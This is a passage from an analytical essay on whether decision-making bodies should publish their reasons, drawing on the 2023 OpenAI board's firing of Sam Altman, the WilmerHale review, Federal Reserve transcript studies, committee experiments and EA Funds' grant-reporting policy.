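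Leaving out her name would not have been enough to conceal her identity, because OpenAI had only a few people senior enough to hold such material and Altman could have guessed the source from a single screenshot. The fund that wanted to quote a team leader's former supervisor had the same problem on a much smaller scale.

As thezvi points out, however, this explanation doesn't account for why the directors didn't tell Murati herself their reasons. They asked her to run the company and then needed her to defend the decision to several hundred upset colleagues. It also doesn't account for their silence about the evidence that didn't depend on her. According to thezvi's summary of Hagey's reporting, Altman had told Sutskever that McCauley wanted Toner to leave the board over an article Toner had written, but McCauley had said no such thing. McCauley could have told the staff this herself. The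 directors could also have mentioned that Altman hadn't told them in advance about the launch of ChatGPT, or that he personally owned a $175 million fund bearing OpenAI's name.

Legal advice may partly explain the board's silence. Witnesses at a trial in 2026 accused the board of following bad legal advice when it fired Altman, but experts interviewed for *OpenAI Ouster About Governance, Not Bad Counsel, Pros Say* (Atkins, 2026) thought poor governance was the more likely cause. Lawyers often tell clients to say as little as possible about a dismissal, because a public accusation can lead to a defamation claim. That advice is sensible for a company parting with one manager, but less so for a board that can't carry out its decision unless the rest of the staff go along with it.

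The directors also misjudged who would object. A person familiar with their thinking told Axios that they had expected an outside campaign against them but not near-unanimous opposition from employees. A short statement might have been enough if only some investors had been angry. The secrecy before the vote had a different purpose. Sutskever testified that he didn't send Altman his memo because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear. That explains the lack of warning, but not the secrecy in the four days after the vote, when Altman already knew what had happened.

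Toner's account also suggests that a case built on many incidents is hard to make in public. *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) reports a May 2024 podcast interview in which she said that Altman had withheld information from the board for years, misrepresented events and in some cases lied outright. "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter", she said. Each time, he "could always come up with some kind of innocuous-sounding explanation", but the accumulation led four directors to stop believing him. If the directors had released one example, Altman could have explained it away as he had before. If they had released 20, they would have needed to check all 20 first. Sutskever has since testified that the process was rushed and that he believed what Murati told him without verifying parts of it with the other people involved.

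Toner gave a fuller explanation of why the directors fired Altman than of why they told so few people. Her interview came six months after the firing and was her first long one since the company's investigation closed. By then her explanation could still affect the directors' reputations, but it was too late to influence the staff's decision to sign the letter.

### The WilmerHale review

After Altman's return, a special committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the episode. The firm read more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews, including some with members of the previous board. When OpenAI announced in March 2024 that the review was finished, it gave the public a summary of a few paragraphs.

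WilmerHale found a breakdown in trust between Altman and the previous directors. It concluded that they had acted within their broad discretion, but without notifying important stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry, or giving Altman a chance to answer their concerns. It also found that the November 17 statement "accurately recounted the prior Board's decision and rationales". On the company's own account, then, the directors had given their real reason for firing him. Almost nobody was satisfied, because nobody outside the board could judge whether it was a good reason.

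According to the summary, WilmerHale found that the decision to remove Altman did not arise from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, the company's finances, or its statements to investors, customers or business partners. The list omits Altman's statements to the board, which were the subject of the directors' complaint, so someone skimming it could easily conclude that the lawyers had cleared him of dishonesty. The summary also records that his conduct "did not mandate removal", which is weaker than finding that the board should have kept him, because a board with broad discretion can dismiss an executive whom it isn't obliged to dismiss.

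Gerut (2024), in *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board*, identified the main gap in OpenAI's announcement, which reported a "loss of trust" without explaining what had caused it. The company published the outcome of the review and a thin rationale. It disclosed that the lawyers had seen 30,000 documents, but not what was in any of them.

In April 2026 Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz returned to the review in a *New Yorker* article about Altman, which they discussed soon afterwards on a podcast, *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz* (Klonick, Farrow and Marantz, 2026). They reported that WilmerHale had never produced a written report. OpenAI's announcement fits this, since it describes the firm briefing the committee "several times" and mentions no report. In another interview, *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth*, Farrow described people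 inside the company who felt that things had been "covered up or deliberately not documented".

Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who led the special committee, had already defended the review in 2024. They stressed the firm's standing, the number of interviews and documents, and the "ample input" from Toner and McCauley, which they said the committee had considered carefully. Lawyers also have respectable reasons to report orally. Opponents in a lawsuit may be able to obtain a written report, and witnesses may speak more freely if they don't expect to read their words later.

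These points suggest that the review was thorough, but they do little to help anyone decide whether to trust its conclusions. Taylor and Summers joined the board as part of the settlement that brought Altman back, so an outsider might reasonably want more than their word. A company that wants to protect its witnesses can publish a redacted report or let a regulator read the full one in private. If nobody writes a report, the company can't do either, even years later when the risks have passed.

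### What came out in court

Elon Musk, who co-founded and helped fund OpenAI, sued Altman, Brockman and the company in 2024, alleging that they had abandoned its charitable mission. The case, *Musk v. Altman*, went to trial in Oakland in the spring of 2026. Altman's removal wasn't the main issue, but Musk's lawyers wanted to show that Altman was dishonest, so the jury heard much of what the directors had left out when they explained the removal.

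Toner testified by video that there had been "no one single cause" but a pattern relating to Altman's "honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight" (Newsday, 2026). McCauley said that the board had "buckets of concerns", including lies, and had "real doubts" about whether it could trust what Altman told it. Sutskever confirmed that his 2023 memo accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". Murati said in a deposition that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board, and that she did not believe him (Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*).

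This testimony complicates the finding that safety had nothing to do with the firing. The directors may not have thought any particular product was dangerous, but they said they couldn't oversee safety if they couldn't rely on what the chief executive told them. The finding and the testimony can both be accurate, but a board that published only the finding would mislead readers.

*Musk v. Altman live updates* (Wang, 2026) reported that Altman disputed the accusations in court, saying there had been "misunderstandings" and that he "was not trying to deceive the board". He called his removal an "incredible betrayal" and, according to Quartz, said the directors had given him little justification beyond the claim that he hadn't been forthcoming with them, so he apparently learned little more than the public did. Other witnesses defended him, including Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI official, who testified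 that Altman had been honest in all their direct dealings, according to The Standard's *Musk's failed court attack on OpenAI could leave lasting scars*.

The jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, as the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026) reported, and it didn't decide who was right. The verdict was advisory, but the judge agreed and dismissed the claims as untimely, according to Engadget's *The jury in the OpenAI case has ruled against Elon Musk*. Readers of the transcript therefore have sworn statements from people on both sides, many of whom had money or reputations at stake, but no ruling on Altman's honesty.

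### Would an early explanation have worked?

There is some evidence that the directors lost because they said so little. The executives asked for an explanation before they threatened to leave, which suggests that a good one might have mattered to them. Murati already shared many of the directors' concerns but turned against them anyway. If they had told her on the Thursday night what they had decided and why, and asked whether she would back the decision, they might have kept her support, or at least found out in time that they didn't have it.

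A detailed explanation might still not have won over the employees, who had other reasons to want Altman back. Many held equity in a company whose value seemed to depend on him, and Microsoft was ready to hire them if they left. The explanation would have relied heavily on material from one executive, some of it secondhand, and would have come out during the dispute. Altman would have denied it, as he did in court. The staff would then have had to choose between four directors most of them barely knew and a leader many admired.

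Later events don't settle the matter either. Most of the accusations became public between 2024 and 2026, and Altman kept his job, which might mean the details would never have changed anyone's mind. But in 2026 he was an established chief executive with a friendly board and a company valued at $852 billion, whereas on the Saturday after the firing he had just lost his position. At trial, OpenAI's lawyers cited the employees' letter as a sign of support for Altman. The letter did show support, but the employees who signed it hadn't heard the testimony that the jury heard.

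The case is fairly good evidence that a true one-sentence rationale can fail badly when the people who must accept a decision cannot check it. It is much weaker evidence that a two-page rationale would have succeeded, because nobody can observe how the weekend would have gone with a better press release.

### Experiments on publishing reasons

Researchers can show people invented decisions with different amounts of explanation and compare their reactions, which nobody can do with OpenAI's real decisions. Jenny de Fine Licht, a political scientist who co-wrote the paper on AI and public decisions that separates outcome, rationale and process transparency, has run several such experiments in Sweden.

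The most useful study for a board or a funder is *When Does Transparency Generate Legitimacy?* (2014), by de Fine Licht, Daniel Naurin and colleagues. Participants read short descriptions of representatives making a decision in a school. The representatives either met behind closed doors, met behind closed doors and carefully justified the decision afterwards, or let people follow the process. Careful justification after a closed meeting raised participants' acceptance of the procedure. Letting people follow the process raised acceptance further only when the representatives behaved much as theorists of democracy would like, listening to one another and arguing on the merits.

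If this carries over, the five-person committee could get most of the available trust by publishing its reasons and keeping its minutes private. Minutes seldom show people at their best, and might show, for instance, that a member hadn't finished reading the proposal.

The effect of openness also depends on the subject of the decision. In *Do We Really Want to Know?* (2011), de Fine Licht tested openness about how a health service sets priorities among patients, and found that it tended to weaken general trust in health care. One possible reason is that participants had not thought much about health services turning patients away until they read about it. A later experiment, *Policy Area as a Potential Moderator of Transparency Effects* (2014), found that openness had better effects for relatively uncontroversial decisions, such as those about culture and leisure, than for decisions that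 trade off human life and well-being.

Readers will probably take it calmly when an AI safety fund explains why it chose one workshop over another. They may not when a developer explains that it released a model after estimating a small chance that the model would help someone kill people, even if the estimate is honest and the decision defensible. That developer might well end up less trusted than a competitor that took the same risk and published nothing.

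Studies outside Sweden give little reason to expect large gains in trust. *The Effect of Transparency on Trust in Government* (Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen, Gregory Porumbescu and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment in the Netherlands and South Korea that found subdued and sometimes negative effects. *Can Sunlight Disperse Mistrust?*, a more recent meta-analysis by Qiushi Wang and Zhen Guan, found that transparency and trust in government were positively related on average, though results varied a lot between studies. That average may overstate the effect of transparency, because in ordinary surveys people who already trust a government may also be more inclined to call it open.

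None of these experiments closely resembles the situation of a safety funder or an AI company. Participants usually read one short text about strangers and answer questions straight away. People who read about AI safety grants often know the applicants, come back year after year, and may have an application of their own pending. They also hear from critics, which participants in the school experiment did not. Still, the experiments undermine the confident claim that a body will gain trust by publishing more.

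### O'Neill's objection

The philosopher Onora O'Neill, who distinguishes trust from trustworthiness, would reply that gaining trust is the wrong aim. In her 2002 Reith Lectures, *A Question of Trust*, she argued that publication may not help people judge whom to trust, because a body can publish misleading material as easily as honest material and readers may be unable to tell them apart. She sees deception rather than secrecy as the threat to trust. A doctor who keeps her patients' records private, for example, can still deserve complete trust.

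Another experiment by de Fine Licht, reported in *Transparency Actually* (2014), makes this objection more worrying. She found that people's opinion of a decision could depend on cues about how open the procedure had been, even when they hadn't looked at the information disclosed. If readers respond to a body's claim to be transparent, an untrustworthy body can make the same claim. The committee could add a page headed "Our commitment to openness" to its website and gain some trust from people who never read its rationales.

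The usual reply is that most people rely on experts to check for them. Very few GiveWell donors have gone through its spreadsheets line by line, but some people have, and the rest can reasonably be reassured that errors tend to be found. Specialists can't find errors in documents that aren't published. On this view, publishing reasons isn't enough to make trust well placed, but outsiders need those reasons to judge whom to trust unless they have some other way to check.

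The disclosure argument suggests that even a reader who can't follow an explanation may learn something from a body's willingness to give it, because a body with strong reasons gains more from publishing them than a body with weak ones. But this works only if a body that exaggerated would get caught. Grossman and Milgrom assumed that sellers couldn't lie. That assumption often fails in AI safety, because the evidence is confidential or the only people able to judge it work for the body or want funding from it. The OpenAI directors asked people to accept a claim that no outsider could verify, and Altman's supporters could make the opposite claim just as easily.

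So O'Neill is right that the volume of published material is a poor target, but her objection favours publishing the parts of a rationale that someone else can check, rather than staying silent. The most useful sentence from the committee of five might be the one giving the research team a 40% chance of a useful result, provided that the committee also said what would count as useful. A stranger can't judge whether the test design deserved praise, but can count how many grants succeed. If the fund made 50 grants at 40% each, about 20 should produce useful results. If only eight did, the stranger would have a good reason to trust the committee's judgment less, however well it had written up its decisions.

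## How being watched changes the way committees decide

Outsiders who count how many of a fund's 50 grants succeeded are judging the committee by its results. If the fund also publishes minutes or named votes, they can judge each member by what he or she recommended, usually years before any result comes in. Prat (2005), in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, showed that when experts care about what others think of their judgment, observing their results helps, but observing their decisions can make those decisions worse. Many people on safety committees care a lot about how others see their judgment, and they don't usually get a bonus for a good grant. Their situation therefore differs from the one Bengt Holmström studied in 1979, when he showed that an employer who can tie pay to what she observes never loses by observing more.

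### An evaluator who wants to look able

Suppose 70% of the proposals that reach a fund are bad. Half of the fund's evaluators can always tell whether a proposal is good, and the other half do no better than a coin flip. No evaluator knows which group they belong to. This is plausible because safety research can take years to pay off, so someone who has judged 20 proposals may still not know whether they are good at it.

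An evaluator reads a proposal and gets the impression that it is good. Out of 100 proposals, 30 are good and 70 are bad, and the average evaluator's impression is right 75% of the time. He will therefore get a good impression of 22.5 of the good proposals and 17.5 of the bad ones. A good impression is right in 22.5 cases out of 40, or 56%, so he should tell the fund that the proposal is good.

Suppose readers see only the evaluator's verdict and take it as sincere. Able evaluators call 70% of proposals bad, because 70% are bad, while the coin-flippers call only half of them bad. Readers will therefore put the chance that he is able at 58% if he says "bad" and 37.5% if he says "good". An evaluator who wants to look able will say "bad" even when he believes the proposal is good.

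Readers would eventually realize that evaluators said "bad" about everything. They would then learn nothing from a verdict and would go back to giving each evaluator a 50% chance of being able. The evaluators as a group would gain nothing, and the fund would miss the three-quarters of good proposals that honest evaluators would have picked out. An outsider might not notice the loss, because an evaluator who always says "bad" is right 70% of the time, compared with 75% for an honest one.

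The evaluator's incentives change if the result later becomes known. If he is right, there is a 67% chance that he is able, and if he is wrong, he can't be. He believes there is a 56% chance that "good" is correct, so saying "good" gives him an average reputation of 0.375, compared with 0.29 for saying "bad", and he does better by being honest.

Grant panels seldom reach that point, because the results of rejected projects rarely become known. Without funding, the work isn't done and nobody learns whether it would have succeeded. The evaluator who said "bad" keeps his 58%, since no later result can show he was wrong. On these numbers, readers would have to learn the results of about 71% of rejected projects before saying "good" served him better.

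In Prat's own example, publishing results alongside verdicts isn't enough either. Good and bad options are equally common, and able experts recognise every good one but do no better than chance on the bad ones. An expert who backs a failure looks average, because able experts also do that, but one who turns down a success cannot be able. Experts therefore say "good" whatever they think, and they are right half the time. If the public saw only whether each decision had worked out, not what the expert had recommended, experts would follow their own impressions and be right 62.5% of the time. A fund could imitate this by reporting how its grants turned out without saying who argued for which.

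Prat finds that publishing decisions is harmless when, roughly, neither possible decision is a much stronger sign of an expert's ability than the other. He also finds that a body can publish its experts' decisions more safely the more often the public sees the results, because "conformism is deterred only by the fear of failure". He therefore expects bodies to keep a decision secret until people can see its consequences. He notes that all of the thirty or so countries with open-government codes allow some secrecy while officials are still deciding.

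Prat's other evidence comes from investment. People who run company pension plans talk to fund managers about strategy before hiring one, while ordinary investors in mutual funds mostly look at returns. Lakonishok, Shleifer and Vishny found in 1992 that the pension funds did worse than the mutual funds. Prat says only that this is consistent with his theory, which is fair because the two kinds of fund differ in many other ways.

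Prat's model leaves out effort. The expert gets an impression of the proposal without doing any work, so an audience can't make him read it more carefully. An audience might have that effect on a real committee, and the best evidence on this comes from a central bank.

### The Federal Reserve's transcripts

The Federal Open Market Committee sets American interest rates. Its 19 members are seven governors in Washington and 12 presidents of regional banks, but only 12 of the 19 can vote at a time. Staff had taped its meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes, and members believed that staff then erased the tapes. Staff did erase them, but only after typing out nearly everything, and they kept a copy of the text.

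Most members learned this in October 1993, while Henry Gonzalez, a congressman angry about the bank's secrecy, was pressing it to open up. Alan Greenspan, who chaired the committee, told Congress that members couldn't debate properly if they expected their half-formed ideas to become public. He feared that the record would become "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". The bank still agreed to publish the old transcripts with a five-year delay, and later did the same for new ones.

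Researchers therefore have near-verbatim records of the same people talking before and after they learned that outsiders would read what they said. Because the members neither chose nor expected the change, comparing these records gives much better evidence than comparing a committee that likes openness with one that doesn't.

Votes are a poor measure of disagreement on the Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee, because members who argued against Greenspan's proposal often voted for it anyway. Meade (2005) read the transcripts from 1989 to 1997 and classified 1,205 statements by whether the speaker agreed with Greenspan's proposed interest rate or wanted a higher or lower one. Members disagreed in discussion about 30% of the time but cast a dissenting vote only about 7.5% of the time. She points to a similar gap at the US Supreme Court in the late 1800s, when justices disagreed in 40%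 of their private conference votes and 9% of their official ones.

In *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, Meade and Stasavage (2008) concluded from the deliberations of the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) that members became less willing to disagree once they knew about the transcripts. In a summary republished in *Did FOMC Transparency Lead to Overly Low Interest Rates?* (2008) on the economics blog Naked Capitalism, they wrote that transparency had "deadened the debate" and led to fewer challenges to Greenspan.

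A before-and-after comparison is weak because other things changed too. The economy moved from recession to growth, which may have left members with less to argue about, and President Clinton appointed governors with more academic backgrounds. Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2017), in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, dealt with this by comparing members with one another. Someone new to the Federal Reserve has more of a reputation to build than someone who has worked there for decades, so newcomers should react more to an audience. Lawrence Roos, a former president of the St. Louis bank, once said that a young president with a family to feed "tends to be more moderate in his opposition to Governors". If newcomers changed more than veterans after 1993, the economy is an unlikely explanation, because everyone in a meeting faced the same economy.

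Their main comparison covers four years on each side of the change and the 19 people who were members when it happened. They counted words, questions and numbers. They also used a topic model, a program that groups words that often occur together, to measure how much each person talked about each of 40 topics. They analysed two parts of each meeting separately. In the review of the economy, members gave assessments they had spent weeks preparing. In the policy discussion, Greenspan said what he wanted to do and the others had to react.

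The first two columns of figures below give the average change among all members. The other two show how much more newcomers changed than colleagues with 20 more years at the Federal Reserve, as a percentage of the pre-1993 average.

| | All members: economy | All members: policy | Newcomers vs veterans: economy | Newcomers vs veterans: policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | +10% (weak evidence) | +30% | no clear change | no clear change |
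| Separate statements | no clear change | −16% | no clear change | −34% |
| Questions | no clear change | −29% | no clear change | −52% |
| Numbers cited | +53% | +45% | +48% | +78% |

Members spoke at greater length and quoted more figures, but they interrupted and questioned each other less. These changes were largest among newcomers. Relative to veterans, newcomers also raised a wider range of topics than before in the review of the economy, which suggests that they had prepared more. In the policy discussion, they kept to a narrower range of topics, and their language was closer to that of people about to agree with Greenspan.

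The evidence that members disagreed less is weaker than the evidence that they asked fewer questions. According to the topic model, newcomers became only about 3.5% more likely than veterans to go along with Greenspan, and members as a whole showed no clear change. When Hansen and colleagues used the earlier study's record of disagreement in their comparison, the result was in the same direction but was not statistically significant.

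The evidence on preparation also has a weakness. As a check, the researchers reran the comparison as if the change had happened in October 1990. Newcomers' use of numbers in the economic review appeared to rise by 47.5%, almost the same as the 48% rise after the real change. The estimate for the false date was too imprecise to count as a finding, and the researchers treat it as noise, but it makes the 48% less convincing. The evidence for an increase in the policy discussion is stronger, because the false date produced no sign of one there.

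The researchers measured members' influence to find out whether preparation or conformity mattered more. A member scored highly if colleagues, especially influential ones, later talked about the same topics, much as a web page ranked highly in Google's original system if important pages linked to it. Newcomers gained influence relative to veterans, by about 1% to 12% depending on the measure, and some of the largest gains were in influence on Greenspan. The researchers concluded that the benefit of better preparation was probably larger than the harm from conformity, but added that this doesn't show that American monetary policy improved.

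Some of this apparent influence could be conformity, because the measure counts similarity as influence. A newcomer who learned to predict what Greenspan would talk about at the next meeting, and raised it first, would look influential without having persuaded him of anything. In the policy discussion, newcomers grew more like their colleagues on one of the three measures of similarity, and that same measure shows the biggest gain in influence from one meeting to the next.

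The committee's culture also matters a great deal. In the years Meade examined, members of the Bank of England's equivalent committee, which has a flatter hierarchy, dissented in 17% of official votes on average. Hansen and colleagues describe how that committee came to split its meetings into a day of free discussion and a day of prepared statements. In 2015 the Bank promised to publish transcripts of the second day, but not the first, after eight years. Hansen and colleagues like this arrangement because the audience can reward preparation without hearing anyone change their mind.

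### Committees in the laboratory

Nobody knows what the members of a real committee privately believed or how good their judgment was, but researchers can control both in a laboratory. *How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation* (Fehrler and Hughes, 2018) reports an experiment in which pairs of participants chose blue or red on behalf of a third person. Red needed both votes; otherwise the choice was blue. Each member got a private hint about which colour was correct. The hint was always right for able members and right somewhat more than half the time for the others. Unlike Prat's experts, members knew how able they were. They took a straw poll, chatted, and then voted. Their earnings depended entirely on how able the third person thought they were.

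When the third person saw only the joint decision, both members shared one reputation, so a member with a poor hint had good reason to admit it and defer to a partner with a better one. When the third person saw everything, admitting to a poor hint would hurt a member's own reputation. Changing sides after the straw poll would also hurt it, because an able member would never need to. The theory therefore predicts that members who are fully observed will stick with their own hints even after hearing better evidence.

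The formulas in the 2016 version of Fehrler and Hughes show how much this could matter. Suppose half of all members are able and the others' hints are right 60% of the time. If only the joint decision is visible, the pair is wrong 10% of the time, whichever colour is correct. If everything is visible, the pair is wrong 4% of the time when blue is correct and 36% of the time when red is correct. This is twice as many mistakes overall, and most of them come from failing to agree on a change that both members should have supported.

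The experiment confirmed the main prediction that pairs would make more wrong decisions when the third person could see everything. However, members told the truth about their hints more often than the theory predicted.

When the third person saw each member's vote but not the discussion, members made about as many mistakes as when everything was public. This was surprising because members could still talk freely and then vote together, so in theory showing the votes should have done no harm. A fund that keeps its minutes private but publishes named votes may therefore get much of the harm of publishing both. It also lets anyone who has bought a member's vote check how that member voted.

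However, the setting was unfavourable to openness. Members were given hints without having to work for them, so being watched couldn't make them prepare better, which is how openness seems to have helped the Federal Reserve. Members also had no stake in whether the decision was right. Someone on a safety committee who cares about the outcome would probably be more willing to risk looking foolish to get it right.

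If blue means holding a model back and red means releasing it, publicity in this example cuts wrongful releases from 10% to 4% but causes many more needless delays. A board that thought a dangerous release far worse than a delay might accept the extra delays.

### The case that an audience improves argument

In these models, vanity is the worst motive anyone has, but real committee members can have worse ones. Suppose one of the five members of the imaginary grant committee wants to fund a team because his housemate works there. In private, he might get away with saying that he knows them and they're great. The political theorist Jon Elster argued in the 1990s that this is harder in front of an audience.

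A speaker in public can't defend a policy by saying that it suits him or his friends, so he has to give a reason that appeals to everyone. If the reason matches his own interest too neatly, listeners will see that it is self-serving, so he may have to ask for a little less than he wanted. He also has to stand by the reason the next time, when it may favour somebody else. Elster called this the civilizing force of hypocrisy, and it works even if nobody's motives improve. If a committee member argues that his housemate's team deserves money because small teams need early support, he will find it awkward to oppose funding the next small team.

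Elster compared the American constitutional convention of 1787, which met behind closed doors, with the French constituent assembly of 1789 to 1791, which debated in front of noisy galleries. He thought that publicity encouraged appeals to principle over open bargaining, but also made speakers play to the crowd. He also thought that the Americans found it easier to admit that someone had persuaded them. Prat cites the American delegate George Mason, who called the secrecy "a proper precaution" because it kept the public from misreading early drafts.

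Evidence from parliaments supports part of Elster's argument. Jürg Steiner, André Bächtiger and colleagues scored debates in several countries for their 2004 book *Deliberative Politics in Action*. Politicians justified their positions more fully and appealed more often to the common good in public sessions, but showed more respect for one another's arguments in closed committees. The comparison is rough because parties have usually decided how to vote before a public debate and are speaking to voters. Daniel Naurin's 2007 book on lobbying in the European Union, *Deliberation Behind Closed Doors*, supports Elster less. It found that business lobbyists already relied heavily on public-interest arguments when they wrote to officials in private, and it found little sign that publicity improved their behaviour.

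Publicity probably changes the reasons committee members give, but it is much less clear whether it changes their decisions. A member who wants to fund his housemate can learn to justify the grant in terms of the public good. The written justification still has some value, because others can hold him to it.

In a 1999 review of experiments on accountability, the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that people who know their audience's views tend to shift towards them. People think more carefully and self-critically when they don't know the audience's views, believe that it cares about accuracy and sound reasoning, and learn before making up their minds that they will have to explain themselves. Those who must defend a decision they have already made mostly look for ways to justify it.

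### Safety boards and grant panels

People who decide on AI safety grants usually know their audience's views very well. A grant evaluator may have read the opinions of most of her likely readers, and may live with one of them. On Lerner and Tetlock's account, publicity is unlikely to encourage careful thought under these conditions. A fund could make it more likely to do so by asking evaluators to write down their reasons before they learn what anyone else thinks, and by telling them from the start that specialists outside their circle will read their reasoning.

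The verdict readers expect also depends on the team. They expect an unknown team to be rejected, as in the example, but may expect a team with famous supporters to get a grant. If 70% of proposals from well-known teams are good, the same arithmetic applies in reverse, and an evaluator who privately thinks one of them is bad protects himself by saying "good". Named verdicts could therefore push a committee towards people it already knows, even if no member is trying to favour a friend. However, the result of a funded project is likely to become known, which gives evaluators a reason to be honest.

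Being watched may encourage contrarianism as well as conformity. Hansen and colleagues point to theoretical work on experts who know how good they are, and who may take unusual positions to show their confidence. People in AI safety often admire independent thinking, so an evaluator might make a strange grant and write it up enthusiastically. A committee of such evaluators could seem very candid while overrating eccentric proposals.

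Safety committees are also much smaller than the Federal Reserve's. Nineteen people spread across a continent will find it hard to hold the real debate outside the meeting. Greenspan did visit governors one by one beforehand, but leaving the governors out made the main results stronger, which suggests that those visits don't explain them. A committee of five can settle a grant over dinner, so even full minutes of its meeting may record only a tidy discussion held after the decision was made.

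A small panel can help as well. If its members are friends, each probably knows a lot about the others' judgment already, so a published vote changes their opinion of one another less than it would among strangers. An outsider who joins such a panel has more to prove, like the newcomers at the Federal Reserve, and may be the first to stop asking questions. Without that pressure, the outsider would be the member most likely to ask why everyone admires a particular applicant.

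Nobody has recordings of safety grantmakers' discussions from before and after they expected their reasoning to be published, so the evidence from this field is mostly anecdotal. Oliver Habryka's write-ups for the Long-Term Future Fund in 2019 show that someone can admit a good deal of doubt under his own name, but he had volunteered to do so, and more reserved colleagues may have reacted differently. Michael Aird decided in 2021 not to publish his forecasts, but he had already made and used them, so his decision doesn't show that expecting readers affected his judgment. An evaluator who softens her opinion before telling her own committee leaves no private version to compare with the published one.

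A fund could test this fairly cheaply. Before each evaluator reads a proposal, the fund could decide at random whether to publish their scores with their name, tell them the decision, and then compare the two sets of scores. With 200 proposals a year, it would soon notice a large difference. It could also check whether evaluators who expected publication wrote longer reasons or asked applicants more questions, which would suggest better preparation.

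The laboratory results suggest caution about publishing initial scores next to final votes. In the opening case, one of the five members changed her mind because of a reviewer's objection, which is what the fund hopes its discussions will do. But an outsider who compares her initial score with her vote may conclude that she had misjudged the proposal, and she may stick to her initial score next time. The committee could explain in its joint rationale that the objection influenced the decision, without saying whose mind it changed.

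Company safety boards have a harder problem, because they deal with dangers that are unlikely but severe. Suppose, as before, that half the experts are able and half are guessing, and that a new model has a 5% chance of being seriously dangerous. One board member gets the impression that it is. Her warning should raise the estimate to about 14%, which might well be enough to justify a delay. If the company publishes her verdict and holds the model back, nobody learns whether she was right. Readers then give her only a 9% chance of being able, because false alarms are far more common than real ones. If she says "safe" instead, the company releases the model, most likely nothing terrible happens, and readers give her, on average, about a 58% chance of being able.

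Leaving her name out would help her less than one might expect, because readers would form the same low opinion of the whole board. She is better off if she can publish the test that worried her, because other specialists can then run it themselves instead of guessing from her verdict whether she is competent.

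## Who takes part when reasons and names are published

A study of the board's decisions can include a member who worries about her reputation, but it would miss any experts who turned down a seat because the company publishes how each member votes. Those experts leave no votes or drafts to study.

### Who has the most to lose

People take part if they expect to gain more than they expect to lose from exposure. The expected loss is the chance that publication harms them multiplied by the size of the harm. For example, a graduate student could spend the summer on AI safety research with a $20,000 grant, or in an ordinary job that she values at $12,000. The grant is worth $8,000 more to her, but she wants to work for a government ministry later and thinks there is a 2% chance that a public page about the grant would keep her out. If she values that career at $500,000, her expected loss from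 the page is $10,000, so she takes the job. A less able classmate with no such plans expects no harm from the page, so he applies for the grant.

When a fund publishes names and the reasons for its decisions, the people with the most to lose don't apply. One might be recovering from a breakdown, another might work for the company whose models she wants to test, and a third might have already promised two other funders that he would work for them full time. The fund would want to lose only the third, but it has no way to count how many people of each kind never applied.

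The damage also depends on who gets the money instead. Suppose the student's project would do 10 units of good, and the best project the fund would otherwise turn down would do 8. If she stays away, the fund pays for the replacement project and loses 2 units. If a cheat who would have done nothing stays away, the fund gains 8. On these invented numbers, the rule could deter four good applicants for every cheat and still break even. In a field with few good applicants, the replacement project might do only 2 units of good, and the rule would then have to deter four cheats to make up for one lost student.

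### EA Funds lets applicants opt out

In November 2021 EA Funds stopped requiring its grantees to appear in public reports. Announcing the change for the organisation in *Public reports are now optional for EA Funds grantees*, abergal and Jonas_ (2021) wrote that opting out would very rarely affect the chances of funding for individuals and new organisations, but might slightly reduce them for established organisations. If the fund managers felt uneasy about using donors' money for a private grant, they might ask to pass the application to private donors or another large funder.

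Asya Bergal (abergal), who chaired the Long-Term Future Fund, explained the change in the comments. Several people had told EA Funds they weren't applying because they didn't want a public report. She said some might worry about future jobs, and others might need money for mental health support and not want that widely known. She wanted her fund to become a good default source of money for individuals and new organisations, and thought reaching more of them outweighed the loss of transparency.

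This is direct evidence that publication kept some people away, but "several" is too vague to show how many. The evidence also comes only from people who were in touch with the fund and willing to say why they hadn't applied.

Donors objected within weeks. One of them, DevonFritz, doubted that paying for someone's mental health support was among the best ways to improve the long-term future. If the fund kept all such grants private, he wouldn't know that he disagreed with it. He suggested publishing a total for each type of private grant, such as $100,000 in a quarter for mental health support, without naming anyone. Bergal liked the idea and guessed that most grantees would agree to it, but she wanted them to be able to opt out of even very broad categories.

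The following April another donor said the news made him less likely to give, and asked how he could be sure that donations weren't disappearing into "mysterious black holes". The new interim head of EA Funds, calebp, replied that it referred private grants to private funders so that donors' money didn't go to projects they could find out little about. He added that EA Funds was mostly for people who were happy to rely on its managers' judgment.

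The fund's reports suggest it made few such referrals. The Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021) mentions two grants, worth $120,000, that it referred to private funders before the policy changed. It referred two more, worth $110,000, in the second half of 2021, and another two, worth $501,000, between January 2022 and April 2023. Private grants became far more common over this period, so the fund must have paid for most of them itself. The announcement had said only that managers might refer grants they were uncomfortable with, and they seem to have been comfortable with nearly all of them.

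A commenter called RobertJones noticed a different problem. Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income to charity, was telling "most people" to donate through a reputable fund, and the first four on its list belonged to EA Funds. Most people can't assess a fund manager's judgment, so if EA Funds was meant for donors who could, Giving What We Can was recommending it to the wrong audience.

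### After FTX

In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed with billions of dollars of its customers' money missing. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of effective altruism's largest donors, and many people in the movement had trusted him. Within days a commenter returned to the announcement to ask whether EA Funds had reconsidered how far the public should trust organisations that don't say where their money goes.

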